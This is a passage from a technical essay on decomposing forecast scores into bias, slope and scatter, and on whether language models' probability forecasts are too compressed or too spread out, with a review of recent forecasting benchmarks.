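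In the method's results for four forecasting systems, the ranking also depended on the component used. System 1 had the best discrimination by Murphy's measure and the least scatter, but the lowest covariance and the worst Brier score. System 2 had the best Brier score but was not the best on any measure of discrimination.

### How many questions are enough?

Siegert derived approximate standard errors for Murphy's terms by calculating how much each term would change if the counts in each forecast group were slightly different, and combining this with an estimate of how much those counts vary from sample to sample. In a simulation with 250 forecasts, intervals of two standard errors on either side of the estimate contained the true value in 91 to 97 of 100 trials.

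The intervals were wide. In the simulation, true reliability was 0.034 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012. Even with ten years of Dresden temperature forecasts, corrected reliability was 0.0004 with a standard error of about 0.0005, so it was indistinguishable from zero.

The slope is easier to handle because it is a difference between two averages. Let n₁ be the number of events and n₀ the number of non-events, and let Var₁ and Var₀ be the variances of the forecasts in the two groups. Then

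standard error of slope ≈ √(Var₁/n₁ + Var₀/n₀)

If the two variances are similar, both are close to the scatter, and the formula simplifies to

standard error of slope ≈ √(scatter / (N × V))

With 500 questions and the same scatter and V as in the example, this standard error is √(0.0765 / 120), or about 0.025. A measured slope of 0.20 would have a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.25. For the example's ten questions, the first formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 (after adjusting the variances for the small groups), so the true slope could easily be zero.

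For the basketball forecasts, which covered 20 games, the simplified formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the best forecaster's slope of 0.280 and about 0.14 for the worst forecaster's slope of −0.075. The worst forecaster's negative slope may therefore be due to chance. Only four of the 38 participants had slopes that differed significantly from zero. Early simulations nevertheless made Yates hopeful that fairly small samples would be enough to judge forecasters.

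Comparing two models takes more data. With the example's scatter and V again, an 80% chance of detecting a slope difference of 0.05 would require about 2,000 questions per model if the models answered different questions. If they answer the same questions, the difference between their slopes is the slope of the difference between their forecasts. About 400 shared questions are then enough when the two models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 within each outcome group.

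The bootstrap is a more general method, useful for bias and scatter or when the approximations are doubtful. It draws N questions at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the components. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each component gives its interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The bootstrap is also less reliable with very small samples. With the ten questions, about one resample in 165 would contain no events, so its slope could not be calculated.

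### Why repeated answers are not extra data

LLMs make it easy to collect a large number of forecasts. Asking 50 questions ten times each gives 500 forecasts but still only 50 outcomes. If the model scored well on a question by luck, it probably did so all ten times.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for this problem, the design effect 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 500 forecasts carry about as much information as 61 independent ones. The standard error of the slope would be about 0.07 rather than 0.025. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing LLMs, cites earlier work showing that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

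The solution is to resample whole questions in the bootstrap, keeping all the answers to each question together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question, which aren't independent either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about translations of a question and questions that share a passage. By that standard, Terranova and colleagues' 7,000 items are closer to 1,000 independent questions. Merkle and Hartman's tournament data contain 8,968 forecasts per system but only 76 questions. Their published intervals come from shuffling the labels, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few questions.

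Another option is to average the answers to each question before calculating the components. This removes the false precision, but the components then describe the averaged answer, which is a better forecast than the single answer most users see. If a model's answers to the same question vary randomly with a variance of 0.01, averaging ten of them lowers the scatter by 0.009 and does not change the expected slope.

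## What pattern should each kind of error leave in the components?

After measuring bias, slope and scatter, an evaluator still has to work out what is wrong with the forecasts. One way to prepare is to distort a set of forecasts in a known way and calculate how each component changes. These calculations show how an error would affect the components, but not whether any language model makes that error.

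### Four simple errors

Suppose a forecaster adds the same amount, a, to every forecast. The mean forecasts for events and non-events both rise by a, so the slope doesn't change. The spread within each group also stays the same, so only the bias changes.

Next, suppose we add random noise to each forecast, with mean zero and variance s², that is unrelated to the original forecast and to the outcome. Over many questions the noise cancels out of both group means, so the bias and the slope don't change. Scatter and the Brier score both rise by s².

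The third error is compression towards 0.5. A forecaster who compresses by a factor k, between 0 and 1, reports

new forecast = 0.5 + k × (F − 0.5)

This multiplies every difference between two forecasts by k. The slope is a difference between two averages, so it is multiplied by k. Scatter is an average of squared differences, so it is multiplied by k². Exaggeration, the fourth error, follows the same formula with k above 1.

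Compression and exaggeration also change the bias, unless the mean forecast happens to be 0.5.

| Error | Bias | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift by a | bias + a | unchanged | unchanged |
| Independent noise with variance s² | unchanged | unchanged | scatter + s² |
| Compression towards 0.5 (k below 1) | k × bias + (1 − k)(0.5 − Ȳ) | k × slope | k² × scatter |
| Exaggeration away from 0.5 (k above 1) | k × bias + (1 − k)(0.5 − Ȳ) | k × slope | k² × scatter |

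The table below shows the effects of applying each of the four errors to the ten forecasts. The noise moves each forecast up or down by 0.1 according to a coin toss, and its row gives the values expected over many such questions.

| | Bias | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.130 | 0.20 | 0.0765 | 0.2470 |
| Shift of 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.20 | 0.0765 | 0.2625 |
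| Noise of ±0.1 | 0.130 | 0.20 | 0.0865 | 0.2570 |
| Compression, k = 0.7 | 0.121 | 0.14 | 0.0375 | 0.2296 |
| Exaggeration, k = 1.2 | 0.136 | 0.24 | 0.1102 | 0.2673 |

Three of these changes make the score worse, but compression improves it. With k = 0.7, the forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.57 and 0.29. The events in those groups happened 67%, 33% and 25% of the time, so the two higher forecasts move closer to the observed rates, and the lowest goes from slightly too low to slightly too high. In Yates's decomposition, the lower slope adds 0.0239 to the score, while the lower scatter subtracts 0.0390 and the smaller bias subtracts 0.0023.

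Hedging means stating probabilities closer to the middle than the available information warrants. The original forecasts were more extreme than the information warranted, so moving them part of the way back corrects overconfidence and isn't hedging. Whether a given amount of compression counts as hedging therefore depends on where the forecasts started.

The Brier score is a poor guide to how much to compress the forecasts. In this example, any k between about 0.03 and 1 improves on the original score. Even k = 0.1, which turns the forecasts into 0.54, 0.51 and 0.47, gives a score of 0.2419.

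### The recalibration factor and a test for overconfidence

A better guide is Mincer and Zarnowitz's recalibration factor, β. To see why, consider all the corrections of the form a + b × F. Whatever b is, the best choice of a removes the bias. That leaves an error of

V + b² × Var(F) − 2b × Cov(F, Y)

With β = Cov(F, Y) / Var(F), this can be rewritten as

Var(F) × (b − β)² + V − β × Cov(F, Y)

Only the first term depends on b, and it is zero when b equals β. The best straight-line correction therefore multiplies each forecast's distance from the mean by β. For the ten forecasts, β is 0.557, so the corrected values are 0.61, 0.44 and 0.22, and their Brier score is 0.2132. This correction is an ordinary regression of outcomes on forecasts. *The Probability Anomaly Correlation and Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2016) recommends it as a direct way to minimise the Brier score, using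 seasonal forecasts of sea surface temperature as its main example.

The same factor can be written with Yates's components, because the covariance is slope × V and the forecast variance is slope² × V + scatter:

β = slope × V / (slope² × V + scatter)

This is below 1 exactly when the denominator is larger than the numerator. Rearranging gives a simple test. The forecasts are too spread out when

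scatter > slope × (1 − slope) × V

The right-hand side is the scatter that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same slope would have. For the ten forecasts it is 0.0384, about half their actual scatter of 0.0765, so the forecasts are too spread out. If their scatter were below 0.0384, β would be above 1 and the forecasts would be too compressed.

Compressing forecasts by k divides β by k. With k = 0.7, β rises from 0.557 to 0.80, so the forecasts are still somewhat too extreme. At k = 0.557, β reaches 1, and any further compression is hedging. At k = 0.4, the forecasts are 0.66, 0.54 and 0.38. The slope is then 0.08 and the scatter is 0.0122, less than the 0.0177 of a calibrated forecaster with that slope. The forecaster is now hedging, but the Brier score of 0.2279 is better than with k = 0.7. An evaluator who saw only the score could not tell that the forecasts had gone from too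 extreme to not extreme enough.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, define miscalibration and discrimination as Siegert does, but correct the forecasts with this straight line instead of the group frequencies. For the ten forecasts, miscalibration is 0.2470 − 0.2132 = 0.0338 and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.2132 = 0.0268. Murphy's versions, 0.0387 and 0.0317, are both larger by 0.0049 because the groups can follow any pattern of observed frequencies, while a straight line can't lower the 0.6 forecasts to 0.33 without also lowering the others too far. Dimitriadis and Puke accept this limitation because a line is less prone to overfitting than isotonic regression, and because they can derive significance tests for the components.

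Passing a calibration test does not show that a model is skilful. In their example from finance, two models forecast the variance of daily returns on S&P 500 futures. The model that used trading data from within each day had a much better average score (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better) but failed the standard calibration test (p = 0.001). The other model passed (p = 0.991) but was worse at distinguishing volatile days from calm ones.

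The factor is also hard to estimate from a few questions. The usual regression formula gives β a standard error of about 0.56 for the ten forecasts, which is too large to rule out a true value of either 0 or 1. With 500 questions in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.07, and a β of 0.557 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too spread out.

### Why a low slope does not prove hedging

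A forecaster can have a low slope because they know little or because they hedge. Yates offered two explanations for why people give probabilities near 50%, which roughly match these two cases. The first is an old principle of probability theory, that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should treat them as equally likely. The second is that people fear looking foolish, as they would if they gave rain a 2% chance just before a deluge, so they may report a more moderate probability than they believe.

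Three forecasters answer questions with a base rate of 0.4, and all have a slope of 0.10. The first is calibrated but has little information. The second could give calibrated forecasts with a slope of 0.25 but compresses them by k = 0.4. The third could give calibrated forecasts with a slope of only 0.05 but exaggerates them by k = 2.

| | Knows little | Hedges | Exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
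| Scatter | 0.0216 | 0.0072 | 0.0456 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Recalibration factor | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.2160 | 0.2052 | 0.2500 |
| Brier score after the best straight-line correction | 0.2160 | 0.1800 | 0.2280 |

We can tell these forecasters apart by their scatter. The hedger has a third as much scatter as a calibrated forecaster with the same slope, and the exaggerator has about twice as much. The correction helps the hedger most, because the hedger's forecasts contained much more information than we would infer from their slope. It does nothing for the forecaster who knows little.

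Multiplying the slope by β gives 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, the slopes the three had before distortion. This product is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which doesn't change when forecasts are shifted, compressed or exaggerated. Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, showed that this squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. For the ten forecasts it is 0.557 × 0.20 = 0.11, so a straight-line correction could make them 11% better than a constant forecast of the base rate, whereas they are 3% worse without it.

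Bias can also be a clue, because compression pulls the mean forecast towards 0.5. If a calibrated forecaster compresses its forecasts by k = 0.7 on events with a base rate of 10%, the mean forecast rises to 22%, a bias of 0.12. On events that happen half the time, the same compression produces no bias.

Hedging can explain only a limited amount of bias. Home teams won 65% of the games in Yates's basketball study, so a forecaster who started without bias and then moved every forecast to 50% would have a bias of −0.15 and a slope of zero. The best forecaster had a bias of −0.160 with a slope of 0.280. Hedging alone can't account for that, so this person must also have underestimated the home teams for some other reason.

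### Why scatter does not prove noise

High scatter is just as ambiguous. The calibrated forecaster described earlier has a slope of 0.30, a scatter of 0.0504 and a Brier score of 0.168. Someone whose forecasts average 0.4 but vary in ways unrelated to the outcome can have the same scatter, with a slope of zero and a Brier score of 0.290. The first forecaster's variation reflects what they know, so removing it would make the forecasts worse.

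In that case the slope settles the matter. It can't settle whether excess scatter comes from noise or from exaggeration. Leaving the bias aside, at least two kinds of forecaster could have produced the slope of 0.20 and scatter of 0.0765 in the example:

- a calibrated forecaster with a slope of 0.20 whose forecasts then picked up noise with a variance of 0.038
- a calibrated forecaster with a slope of 0.11 who exaggerated by a factor of 1.8

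Both forecasters have a β of 0.557, and the best straight-line correction brings both Brier scores to 0.2132. But if the first forecaster's noise is different each time it answers, averaging many answers to each question would bring its score to 0.192, while averaging would not improve the second forecaster's score.

The test for overconfidence therefore checks whether forecasts are too spread out, whatever the cause. If a coin toss moves each of the relabelled forecasts (2/3, 1/3 and 1/4) up or down by 0.1, β falls from 1 to about 0.76. The stated probabilities are then too extreme on average, although the forecaster has no tendency to exaggerate.

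Asking a model the same question several times gives an estimate of the noise, since a fixed tendency to exaggerate doesn't make its answers differ from one another. But this measures only the noise that varies between answers. If a model always reacts to the same irrelevant detail in a question, every answer will contain that error, and averaging the answers won't remove it.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different scoring rules and collected five answers from each copy to each of 965 questions. To separate noise from information, they fitted the bias-information-noise model, a statistical model that assumes the forecasts arise from hidden, normally distributed quantities. Two of the copies had almost the same Brier score, but the one that scored 0.1648 stood out for its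 information and the one that scored 0.1653 for its low noise.

Yates's components can't make this distinction on their own, but they are exact, while these estimates depend on the assumed model. The fitted model's implied improvements in Brier score differed from the observed improvements by roughly one to two percent of the untrained model's score. The fitted model also has no separate parameter for exaggeration, so any exaggeration shows up as bias, information or noise.

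A second set of forecasts for the same questions, for example from a different prompt, can also help. Suppose the slope falls from 0.20 to 0.14 and the scatter from 0.0765 to 0.0475. The slopes imply that k is 0.7, which would reduce the scatter to 0.0375, so the remaining 0.01 would be new noise. This calculation works only if the model used the same information both times, because ignoring some of its evidence under the second prompt would also lower the slope.

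### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these patterns assume that distortions are linear, that noise is unrelated to the outcomes, and that no forecast runs into 0 or 1.

The same pattern approximately holds when the change in the forecasts is mildly nonlinear. Suppose the forecaster takes the square root of the odds, so that 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The other two forecasts become 0.55 and 0.33. No single k describes all three changes, but the slope falls to 0.121, or 0.604 of its old value. Multiplying the old scatter by the square of 0.604 gives 0.0279, close to the actual new scatter of 0.0266.

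Larger departures can hide errors completely. Suppose a forecaster gives forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the observed frequencies are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The middle forecasts are too close to 0.5 and the outer ones are too far from it. The slope is 0.2, V is 0.25 and the scatter is 0.04, which is what a calibrated forecaster with the same slope and V would have, so β is 1. The bias is also zero. Murphy's reliability does detect the error, with a value of 0.0125. A model that is underconfident on one topic and overconfident on another can pass the test in the same way, and if both topics receive the same forecast values, Murphy's reliability may also fail to detect the problem.

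Noise can be correlated with the outcomes by chance or for a systematic reason. If a coin toss raises or lowers each forecast by 0.1, the slope typically moves by about 0.06 with ten questions, but only about 0.01 with 500. A systematic correlation doesn't shrink with more questions. For example, a model's slope will be lower if it gives higher probabilities to events that sound dramatic and those events happen less often than others. Deference to a user can also be correlated with the outcomes, because users are sometimes right.

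The limits at 0 and 1 cause more trouble, because they make noise look partly like compression. Suppose a coin toss moves each of the ten forecasts up or down by 0.2. A forecast of 0.9 becomes either 0.7 or 1, since 1.1 is impossible, so it averages 0.85 instead of 0.9. Over many such questions, the slope falls from 0.20 to 0.183, the bias falls from 0.13 to 0.115, and scatter rises by 0.026 instead of the expected 0.04. The limits also affect exaggeration. With k = 1.5, the 0.9 forecasts would become 1.1. Cutting them off at 1 gives a slope of 0.27 and a scatter of 0.145, where the formulas predict 0.30 and 0.172.

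*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) starts from two findings that seem to contradict each other. Studies that average people's answers at each true probability generally find them too cautious, while studies that measure how often people are right at each level of confidence tend to find them overconfident. Random error can produce both results, because it pushes the average answer inwards near the ends of the scale and makes individual answers more spread out than they should be.

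Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, apply the argument to questions with two options, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose someone's honest confidence is 55% on a hard question and 95% on an easy one, and a coin toss moves each answer up or down by 10 points. On the hard question they say 65%, or 50% because the scale goes no lower, which averages 57.5%. On the easy question they say 85% or 100%, which averages 92.5%. Noise alone has produced a positive bias on the hard question and a negative one on the easy question. Juslin and colleagues fitted an error model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory, and it closely reproduced the calibration curve. After they controlled for the ends of the scale and for a statistical dependence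 between accuracy and measured overconfidence, the difference between hard and easy questions almost disappeared across the studies they reviewed.

Averaging repeated answers doesn't undo the inward push, because the noise shifts the average too. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* notes that the median forecast avoids this problem. In the example with 95% confidence, if the noise were usually small and only occasionally large, the median answer would stay close to 95% even though the mean fell. An evaluator who suspects noise near the ends of the scale can calculate the components twice, once from each question's mean answer and once from its median. If the slope is clearly higher with the medians, some of the apparent compression probably came from noise.

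## Do language models hedge or overstate when they forecast?

Published studies disagree on whether language models hedge or overstate. One research team improved its forecasts by pushing them away from 50%. A later study applied the same correction to a single model's forecasts and made them worse, and another found overconfidence in all five models it tested. A likely reason for the disagreement is that some researchers score single answers and others score averages of several. Slope and scatter would show whether forecasts are too compressed or too spread out. None of the studies reports them, but one published enough detail to calculate them.

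### Stretching the log-odds

The best-known argument that language models hedge comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several LLM agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor agent then looks up facts on which they disagree. The paper describes LLMs as too cautious, often forecasting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. It suggests that training on human feedback is the likely cause.

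Their remedy is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds, ln(F / (1 − F)). Log-odds are zero for a forecast of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The correction is

new log-odds = s × old log-odds + c

where researchers normally fit the stretch s and the shift c to past forecasts and outcomes. A stretch above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a stretch below 1 pulls them towards it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the same kind of curve to describe people's errors, with the stretch capturing judgments that are too extreme or too timid and the shift capturing a lean towards one outcome.

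To avoid overfitting, Alur and colleagues left out the shift and fixed the stretch at √3, about 1.73, a value taken from earlier theoretical work. This turns a forecast of 0.6 into 0.67, 0.9 into 0.98 and 0.2 into 0.08. On a set of ForecastBench questions, the average of several runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction. The corrected scores were as follows.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older question set |
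|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with a fixed stretch lowered the Brier score by 5.6%. The straight-line correction, which uses the recalibration factor β, lowered it by only a third as much. If the forecast variance were 0.1, β would be only about 1.14, even if none of that improvement came from removing bias. Platt scaling probably did better because it moves forecasts near 0.25 and 0.75 a long way but barely changes those already close to 0 or 1. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements for forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4.

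The hedging in these data was much milder than in the report's example. Turning 60% into 85% requires multiplying the log-odds by 4.3. The best multiplier for the system's forecasts was 2.27, which turns 60% into about 72%.

The superforecasters' forecasts also needed correcting, with a best stretch of 1.72, almost exactly √3, so training on human feedback can't be the whole explanation. Both sets of forecasts combine several opinions, and averaging can compress forecasts even when nobody hedges, as with the two calibrated forecasters whose average was 25% for events that never happened.

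### The same stretch on single answers

Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested the fixed stretch again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), using GPT-5.1 with web search. The test had 243 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms and 1,344 generated from data series, all released between May and July 2026, with equal weight on the two groups. The stretch raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which if anything should have encouraged hedging.

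The score of 0.1517 comes from one run of the model per question. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs without stretching the forecasts, the score improved to 0.1417. Averaging repeated answers doesn't change the expected bias or slope, so nearly all of this 0.010 improvement must come from lower scatter. This implies that GPT-5.1's answers to the same question typically varied by about 10 percentage points around their mean.

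A reduction of this size can turn forecasts that are slightly too spread out into ones that are too compressed. For example, suppose a hypothetical forecaster has a slope of 0.40, no bias and an outcome variance V of 0.24, and averaging removes 0.010 of scatter.

| | One answer | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scatter | 0.0616 | 0.0516 |
| Scatter of a calibrated forecaster with this slope | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
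| Recalibration factor β | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Brier score | 0.148 | 0.138 |

The same model's single answers need a little shrinking, but their average needs a little stretching. Both Bridgewater results could therefore be right. Stretching GPT-5.1's ten-run average would test this directly, but the paper reports stretching only for single runs.

The failed stretch doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 overstates, either. Suppose a forecaster says 75% when the true probability is 80%. The forecaster is hedging, and a stretch of about 1.26 would correct the forecast. A stretch of √3 would move it to 87%, further from the truth than 75%. The GPT-5.1 result is therefore evidence against strong hedging but is consistent with mild hedging. The score also worsened by only 0.0025, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether that change was statistically significant.

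### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

Most of the evidence for overconfidence comes from Nel (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which introduces a benchmark called KalshiBench. Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after October 1, 2025, when the models' training data had already ended. The models could not search the web. The prompt told them to be calibrated and asked for their reasoning, a yes-or-no answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes".

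Nel measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins and averages the absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency. The ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against about 0.24. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning can make calibration worse.

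The larger errors are probably due in part to the benchmark scoring confidence in "no" as confidence in "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions, although 60% of the events did not happen. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" 299 times and been right about 41% of the time. Nel reports an accuracy of 65.3%, so the model must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in "no".

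The same check is possible for all five models, because Nel published the number of forecasts and the observed frequency in each bin.

| Model | Accuracy of the yes-or-no answers | Accuracy if forecasts above 50% count as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 40.7% |

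Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers, so the Brier scores and calibration errors of the other four are unreliable. The finding of overconfidence still holds in a weaker form, because Nel also reports that average confidence in the chosen answer exceeded accuracy by 5 percentage points for Claude and by 9 to 16 points for the others. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time.

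Claude's bins are detailed enough to calculate Yates's components. The bias is +0.04, the slope 0.18 and the scatter 0.064, and together with V they reproduce the published Brier score of 0.227. A calibrated forecaster with the same slope would have a scatter of only 0.036. β is about 0.61 (standard error about 0.10), so Claude's forecasts were clearly too spread out. Events it gave less than a 10% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave more than a 90% chance happened 70% of the time.

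The √3 stretch helped another forecasting system, but applying it to Claude's bin averages would raise the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.246. The original score is slightly better than that of always forecasting the base rate, and the stretched score would be worse.

### A better score with less discrimination

In their study of six models and 3,000 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues also tested models without web search. They published Murphy's terms for Claude Opus on events that resolved by the end of 2024, which is within the model's training period, and on events that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, which is almost entirely after it. They did not specify which of their two Opus versions these terms describe.

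| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 | −0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |

Opus's Brier score improved by 0.014 on events the model could not have read about, because the outcomes of these later events were more one-sided. This reduced uncertainty, which is the Brier score of a constant forecast of the base rate, by 0.018. Opus's advantage over that constant forecast therefore shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

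Resolution fell by almost 30%, as we would expect if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes. Better calibration made up for most of the loss. The 95% intervals overlap for both terms (0.040 to 0.061 against 0.027 to 0.045 for resolution), so neither change is certain. The comparison would be less useful for Sonnet 4.6, whose training data run to January 2026, because about 42% of its "after" questions resolved before that cutoff.

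Murphy's terms don't show whether the remaining calibration error comes from hedging or overstatement. Reliability squares the gap between forecast and observed frequency, so a forecast that is 10 points too moderate receives the same penalty as one that is 10 points too extreme. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the leading models converge on "the same hedged predictions". Their evidence is that the models' errors became more similar after the cutoff. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and among the four Claude models it rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

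These correlations show that the models resemble each other, but not that they are cautious. Two models that always forecast 31% have perfectly correlated squared errors, because both score 0.48 when the event happens and 0.10 when it doesn't. So do two copies of an overconfident model. If the models have no useful information about an event, forecasting the base rate is correct and isn't hedging. The similarity matters more when combining models, because averaging the four Claude models will remove less error than averaging four independent forecasters.

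### Forecasts against known probabilities

Researchers can observe the outcomes of real events but not their true probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking 24 models about simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, give the model a written report on its state, and run the simulation forward 1,000 times to find how often each event occurs.

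In a city simulator, every model overestimated rare events. On 940 questions whose true probabilities were at most 5% and averaged 1.5%, the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. In a strategy game, mean forecasts for rare events were between 13% and 34%, while the true probabilities averaged 2%.

Selecting questions by their true probability can make a calibrated forecaster appear to hedge. Suppose half of a set of events have a probability of 2% and half have 18%, and nothing in the report distinguishes them. A calibrated forecaster gives 10% for all of them. On the 2% events alone, these forecasts appear 8 points too high. Random error near the bottom of the scale adds to the apparent hedging, as it did in the studies of people that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu examined.

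Forecasts on the strategy game's other questions suggest overstatement. Lee and colleagues chose 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, which gives those probabilities a standard deviation of about 0.26. No model's forecasts had a correlation above 0.27 with the true probabilities, while a simple average over other simulated games had a correlation of 0.47. Since β equals the correlation times the true probabilities' standard deviation divided by the forecasts' standard deviation, forecasts with a correlation of 0.27 are too spread out once their standard deviation exceeds 0.07. Almost any set of forecasts that isn't nearly constant will exceed that.

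When the models gave ranges for quantities in the same game, the ranges should have contained 90% of outcomes but contained between 22% and 77%. Lee and colleagues point out that the ranges were not necessarily too narrow, because ranges centred on the wrong value would also miss. Still, the same models can appear to hedge on one kind of question and overstate on another.

### Models, search and question sets

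Averaging is the simplest explanation for the conflict between the two Bridgewater studies, since both used ForecastBench questions and gave the models web search. But the studies also used different models and different sets of questions. The table lists what each study would have needed to report to show whether forecasts were too compressed or too spread out.

| Study | Web search | Forecast | Missing figures |
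|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Yes | Average of several runs | Slope, scatter and base rate for single runs and for the average |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Single run | The same, for one run and for ten |
| Nel | No | Single answer | Slope and scatter, after checking which outcome each number refers to |
| Li and colleagues | No | Single answer | β before and after the cutoff |
| Lee and colleagues | No, but a written report | Single answer | Covariance of forecasts with true probabilities, and forecast variance |

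The choice of model can matter even when the questions are the same. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked LLMs whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and had a Brier score of 0.223, worse than always forecasting the base rate. Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.148 by making the forecasts less extreme. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130 without correction.

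On its own, the bias in that study would have wrongly suggested that every model was hedging. About 75% of the trials reached completion, but the models' mean forecasts were all between 66% and 71%. Pulling forecasts towards 50% would lower the mean in this way. But DeepSeek's mean forecast was also too low, and DeepSeek was not hedging, since it nearly always answered 0 or 100.

DeepSeek's results also show why repeated runs are worth collecting. For most trials, the other models' answers varied by only about 2 percentage points between runs. DeepSeek gave the same answer in all six runs for 43% of the trials, but for 21% its answers switched between 0% and 100%. Averaging the runs would turn some of these answers into forecasts near 50%, so a model that gives extreme answers in single runs could look cautious.

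The way researchers obtain a probability can also affect whether a model appears to hedge or overstate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that stated forecasts were overconfident, and that when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing "yes" or "no", the reasoning often pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1. A study that uses those probabilities may therefore find more overstatement than one that asks the same model for a number.

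The effect of search on hedging is harder to isolate. Alur and colleagues found a close link between the quality of a system's search and the quality of its forecasts, but a better score doesn't show whether the forecasts are overconfident or underconfident. Search gives a model better information, which should justify more confident forecasts, but it can also reveal other people's forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that every model it tested converged on the crowd's forecast when it could see the market price, so the model's calibration in that case is mostly the market's. Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to keep out information from after the forecast date, which also made it harder for the model to copy market prices.

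In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) measured how much independent information language models lose when they see an outside forecast first. They asked four open models about 4,974 questions without showing them any outside forecast. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the recalibrated outside forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones still improved the score by 3.4%. In a separate comparison, the possible gain from combining the forecasts fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 when a model saw the outside forecast first. A forecast that has moved towards the market price may be better calibrated, but combining it with the market price improves the score less.

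Studies of football forecasts find little sign of hedging or overstatement. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent calibration bias, but it averaged the forecasts of seven model versions before drawing its calibration curves, so underconfidence in some models could have cancelled overconfidence in others. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.068 and 0.116 for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 104 matches. These values could be noise, because with so few matches even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.09 if its confidence levels were spread evenly over six bins.

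Even with more matches, ECE wouldn't show whether a model hedges or overstates, because it ignores the sign of each gap between forecast and observed frequency. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports ECE alongside the Brier score because a model that separates events well can get a good Brier score while being overconfident. That is a good reason to measure calibration separately, but a high ECE could equally come from hedging.

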